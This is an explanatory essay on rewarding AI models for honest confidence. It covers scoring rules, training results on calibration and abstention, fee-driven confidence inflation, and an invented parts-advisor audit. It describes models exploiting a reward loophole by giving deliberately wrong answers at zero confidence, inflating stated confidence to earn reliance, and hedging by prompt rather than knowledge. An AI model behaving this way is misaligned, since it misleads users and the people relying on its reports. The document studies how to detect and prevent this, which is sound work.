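The model concerns theft. Bluffing about confidence is less tempting than stealing, because it usually earns an agent at most one undeserved fee. It is also less risky, because customers notice missing money sooner than they notice that an agent's "85 per cent sure" has been right only 71 per cent of the time. If an agent changed its name after every 20 jobs, each group of customers would have too few results to be confident that it was bluffing.

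## Designing rewards under which stating uncertainty pays

Although a market can confiscate a thief's deposit, it can't fairly fine an agent for failing once after saying it was "85 per cent sure". A proper scoring rule avoids this problem by setting a penalty for each combination of stated confidence and result, chosen so that an adviser minimises its average penalty by stating the probability it believes.

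The best-known example is the Brier score, the quadratic rule from the section on users' reactions. An adviser that states confidence q loses (1 − q)² if its answer is right and q² if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. An adviser that is 60 per cent sure loses 0.24 on average if it says so, 0.28 if it claims 80 per cent and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

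A model trained on this penalty alone has a loophole. It can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0 per cent confidence and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

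For any answer, the model does best to state a confidence of p, the chance that the answer is right, and its average reward is then p². Because p² grows with p, the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, do not close the loophole. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. On average, an adviser that honestly says "60 per cent" loses 0.67 points to this penalty and gains only 0.6 for correctness, so it would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

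Damani and colleagues' reward favours answering over abstaining, even when the answer is unlikely to be right. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right, stated with 10 per cent confidence, earns 0.01 on average, while an abstention would earn 0. The user then decides how much confidence is enough. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove that the reward is equivalent to a test with a random threshold. An examiner draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, counts the answer only if the stated confidence reaches t, and then gives 1 − t for a right answer or deducts t for a wrong one. The reward is twice the average result across all thresholds.

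### Training models to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in separate runs on maths problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had too little information. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. "Unfamiliar" means question sets on which the model had not trained.

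| Training questions and reward | Accuracy, familiar (%) | Calibration error, familiar (points) | Accuracy, unfamiliar (%) | Calibration error, unfamiliar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9 | 26 | 52.5 | 49 |
| Maths, correctness and Brier | 72.7 | 10 | 50.9 | 25 |
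| Maths, examples first, then correctness and Brier | 72.2 | 8 | 43.8 | 18 |

On familiar questions, calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, the calibration error roughly halved, but the remaining gap of 21 points means that answers given with 80 per cent confidence could be right only 59 per cent of the time. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in rival answers often added up to more than 100 per cent. The last row shows the results when the model studied 500 examples of how to analyse its uncertainty before the main training. It ended up better calibrated but lost 7 points of accuracy on unfamiliar questions, possibly because it had forgotten other skills.

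The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. Prompting the correctness-only HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9 points even without that analysis.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score but avoided its loophole by fixing each answer before the model stated its confidence. With training, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on trivia questions fell from 35 points to 2, while its accuracy stayed at 63 per cent. Its confidence also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 59 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent afterwards (counting ties as half).

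A probe of the model's internal activity reached 82 per cent. Much of the information was therefore already inside the model but not expressed in its answers. For trivia at least, this suggests that a missing incentive explains overconfidence better than missing knowledge does.

The skill carried over unevenly. Calibration error fell from 45 points to 11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 29 on commonsense questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

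Two more recent papers change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated number with a readout that training can adjust directly, though this helps users only if the product displays the readout. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on Damani and colleagues' reward to train models that consider a distribution of answers.

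### Training models to abstain

Many users would rather see "I don't know" than a wrong answer marked "20 per cent". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average results on four sets of factual questions, without access to documents.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
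| None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Example answers that include "I don't know" | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Per 100 questions, the model trained with TruthRL gave 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones than the model rewarded only for right answers. The extra guesses would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less than about a sixth as much harm as a right answer did good. The model trained on example answers abstained too often. It made nearly as many errors as the TruthRL model but gave only about half as many right answers.

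Training a model to abstain doesn't always reduce its right answers. When Llama 3.1 8B could consult documents, TruthRL cut its errors on one of the four sets from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent and raised its right answers from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent.

But TruthRL trains with a single penalty for errors. If an error harms a user four times as much as a right answer helps, the TruthRL model in the table scores 18.6 − 4 × 12.9 = −33, and the user would do better with a model that never answered. Earlier attempts to train one model to adapt to a penalty stated in its prompt had largely failed, for a mundane reason that He and colleagues identified.

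The usual training method samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses are wrong and two are abstentions. The rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and −9, −9, 0 and 0 if it is 9. Both groups become −1, −1, 1 and 1 after the division, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the model rarely had a chance to learn what the stated penalty meant.

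He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds, to stop a few huge penalties from dominating training. Their version of Qwen3-4B did respond to the prompt. As the requested accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent, it abstained on 49 per cent of questions instead of 19, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 68 to 81 per cent, still 9 points short of the accuracy requested.

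The training worked much better for reasoning than for recall. On competition maths, raising the threshold removed wrong answers far faster than right ones. On SimpleQA, the larger 30-billion-parameter model could answer only about 8 per cent of questions correctly. It abstained often enough to more than halve its losses, but the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate than before. Its hedging seems to have depended on the prompt rather than on what it knew. He and colleagues also trained a model with the Brier-based reward, but its stated confidence was no help on SimpleQA.

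### When being relied on earns a fee

These rewards are designed for an adviser that gains nothing from what the user does next. Suppose a user relies on any answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 per cent, and the adviser earns a fee each time. An adviser that is 60 per cent sure adds only 0.2² = 0.04 to its average Brier loss by claiming 80. If the fee is worth more than that on the same scale, the adviser gains by overstating its confidence. With a fee of 0.09, every adviser that is more than 50 per cent sure gains by claiming at least 80. If all levels of confidence between 50 and 80 are equally common, the answers with inflated confidence are right only 65 per cent of the time.

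Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) prove in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that anyone who uses a scored report to decide whom to rely on creates this conflict. If the chance of being relied on rises in a straight line with stated confidence, then under the Brier score every adviser overstates their confidence by the same amount, except near 100 per cent, and the user can subtract it. But a straight-line rule also accepts some answers the user should reject and rejects some the user should accept. A rule that accepts exactly the right answers has to bend or jump somewhere, and then the overstatement varies from one adviser to another.

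*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, ordinary training moves a neural network towards an inflated report even if the adviser doesn't reason about its fee.

Lovén and Tarkoma's way out is to accept the exaggeration and set a higher bar. The user raises it until an adviser that is exactly 80 per cent sure would lose as much by inflating as the fee is worth. Under the Brier score,

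bar = 0.8 + √fee.

With a fee of 0.01, the bar is a stated 90 per cent. An adviser that is 79 per cent sure would lose 0.0121 by claiming 90, more than the fee, so it tells the truth. One that is 81 per cent sure would lose only 0.0081, so it claims 90. The user therefore relies on exactly the answers that are more than 80 per cent likely to be right, although every adviser between 80 and 90 per cent sure has exaggerated. The bar can also be gradual. With these numbers, the chance of being relied on can rise steadily from 0 at a stated 85 per cent to 1 at 90, but no more slowly than that.

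With a fee above 0.04, the bar would have to exceed 100 per cent, so the user can accept only claims of complete certainty, and only some of the time. With a fee of 0.08, the user would accept these claims half the time, which wastes half of the good answers. The logarithmic score always allows a workable bar because it sets no limit on the loss from false certainty.

The higher bar also requires the user to know how much the adviser values being relied on compared with being accurate. For a language model, that depends on training that few outsiders can inspect. Even with the higher bar, the number is still misleading for other readers, such as a doctor who uses a triage score to decide whom to see first. The adviser reports honest numbers again if it has to pay back exactly what it gains from being relied on. An AI model has no money, but its vendor could make the payment.

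Reputation can partly replace a scoring rule if outsiders can compare many forecasts with results. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) made this comparison for the property website Redfin, which labelled a home "hot" if it had at least a 70 per cent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of 2,150 hot homes in and around Chicago, only 53.1 per cent had an accepted offer in that time.

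In one model, a platform wants customers to buy, but its reputation suffers more the further its forecasts are from the truth. Customers can take the forecasts at face value if this damage is large, but if it is small, the platform makes more extreme claims and customers act on them only some of the time.

Even then, the platform can withhold what it knows. Suppose it knows which 30 of 100 products are good, and customers buy any product with at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. The platform labels 60 products "50 per cent", including all 30 good ones, and the other 40 "0 per cent". Both labels are perfectly calibrated, yet half of the products customers buy are bad. This is another reason for buyers of AI advice not to rely on calibration alone.

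### Paying an adviser after a failure

Some advisers are too cautious, and a harsher penalty for errors would make them more so. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) consider an adviser who recommends too few risky projects because only recommended projects can visibly fail. They show that paying the adviser after a failure is a cheaper remedy than a bonus for success.

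In their numerical example, the adviser needs encouragement to recommend projects with about a 51 per cent chance of success, but the average recommended project has a 63 per cent chance. A promise of 1 euro after a success is worth 51 cents to an adviser hesitating over a borderline project, and it costs the firm an average of 63 cents per recommendation. A promise of 1 euro after a failure is worth 49 cents and costs 37. The failure bonus provides the same encouragement for about 39 per cent less, because the success bonus goes mostly to projects the adviser would have recommended anyway.

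The firm should still leave some of the excess caution in place, because the last few projects it could encourage barely break even and aren't worth the extra payments. Instead of paying cash, it can promise not to demote the adviser over a reasonable failure, which gives the same incentive. Keeping internal vetoes confidential also protects the adviser's reputation, but in the example the adviser needs no further encouragement once reviewers catch about 5 per cent of bad projects.

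The result assumes an adviser who shares the firm's aims and doesn't know their own ability. Paying a bluffer after failures would encourage more bluffing. The saving also doesn't matter in training, where rewards cost nothing and a developer can lower the penalty for errors instead. But the idea suits the earlier example of a hospital that withdraws an AI assistant after one dangerous answer. The hospital could promise to keep the assistant if its record justified its stated confidence.

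### Assessing an invented adviser

Suppose a tractor repair firm is trying out PartFinder, an invented AI adviser that tells mechanics which replacement part to order. A right answer saves 50 euros of a mechanic's time. A wrong answer costs 200 euros in delay and postage. If PartFinder abstains, the mechanic phones the manufacturer as before. The vendor earns 5 euros for every part a mechanic orders on PartFinder's advice.

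The firm loses four times as much from an error as it gains from a right answer, so it first sets the error penalty, L, to 4. PartFinder should then answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. The firm puts this rule in the prompt and tests PartFinder on 1,000 old repairs for which the right part is known. PartFinder answers 700 and gets 595 right, for a score of 595 − 4 × 105 = 175.

PartFinder's overall accuracy of 85 per cent was above the 80 per cent threshold, but the 200 answers with the lowest stated confidence were right only 65 per cent of the time. Without them, the score would have been 325. If the least confident answers are right less than 80 per cent of the time, the penalty isn't working. The firm should also make PartFinder answer the 300 questions it declined. If it gets more than 80 per cent of them right, it is too cautious.

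Next, the firm adds questions that nobody could answer. It deletes the serial number from some records so that several parts fit equally well. Because a missing number is easy to spot, it gives other records a number that belongs to no known machine. If PartFinder declines 40 per cent of these questions and 35 per cent of the ordinary ones, it can barely tell them apart. The firm can also raise the threshold in the prompt to 95 per cent. If PartFinder then abstains more but its remaining answers are no more accurate, it is responding to the prompt without getting better at picking out the questions it would get wrong.

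The vendor's pay also matters because, although PartFinder itself receives no money, the vendor decides which version to release and has a reason to prefer the one that sells more parts. If the contract also deducts 100 euros times the squared error in stated confidence, raising a 60 per cent answer to 80 costs the vendor 4 euros on average and earns it 5. Paying the vendor a flat monthly fee instead removes that gain. If the vendor refuses, the firm can raise the deduction to 500 euros times the squared error, which makes the 5 euros worth 0.01 on the Brier scale, and order only when the stated confidence is at least 90 per cent.

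If a contract still rewards reliance, answers tend to cluster at or just above the bar. With the flat fee and a bar of 80, such a cluster is suspicious, especially if its answers are right less often than their stated confidence implies. With the bar at 90, some clustering is normal, and the arrangement has failed only if fewer than 80 per cent of the clustered answers are right.

The firm also has to see the errors. Mechanics scan each part when they fit it, and the firm's records link the result to PartFinder's answer, its stated confidence and the version of the model. About 100 results are enough to show that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right only 80 per cent of the time. An exaggeration half that size takes about four times as many results to detect. If recorded errors fall but just as many parts go back to the warehouse, mechanics have stopped recording errors.

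Finally, the firm tests PartFinder's confidence in a fixed set of answers with and without a statement that the vendor's renewal depends on the number of orders. PartFinder fails if the statement raises its average confidence, say from 72 to 81 per cent, or shrinks the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. The firm should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. As long as PartFinder fails, mechanics should ignore its stated confidence and judge its answers by its record on each type of part.
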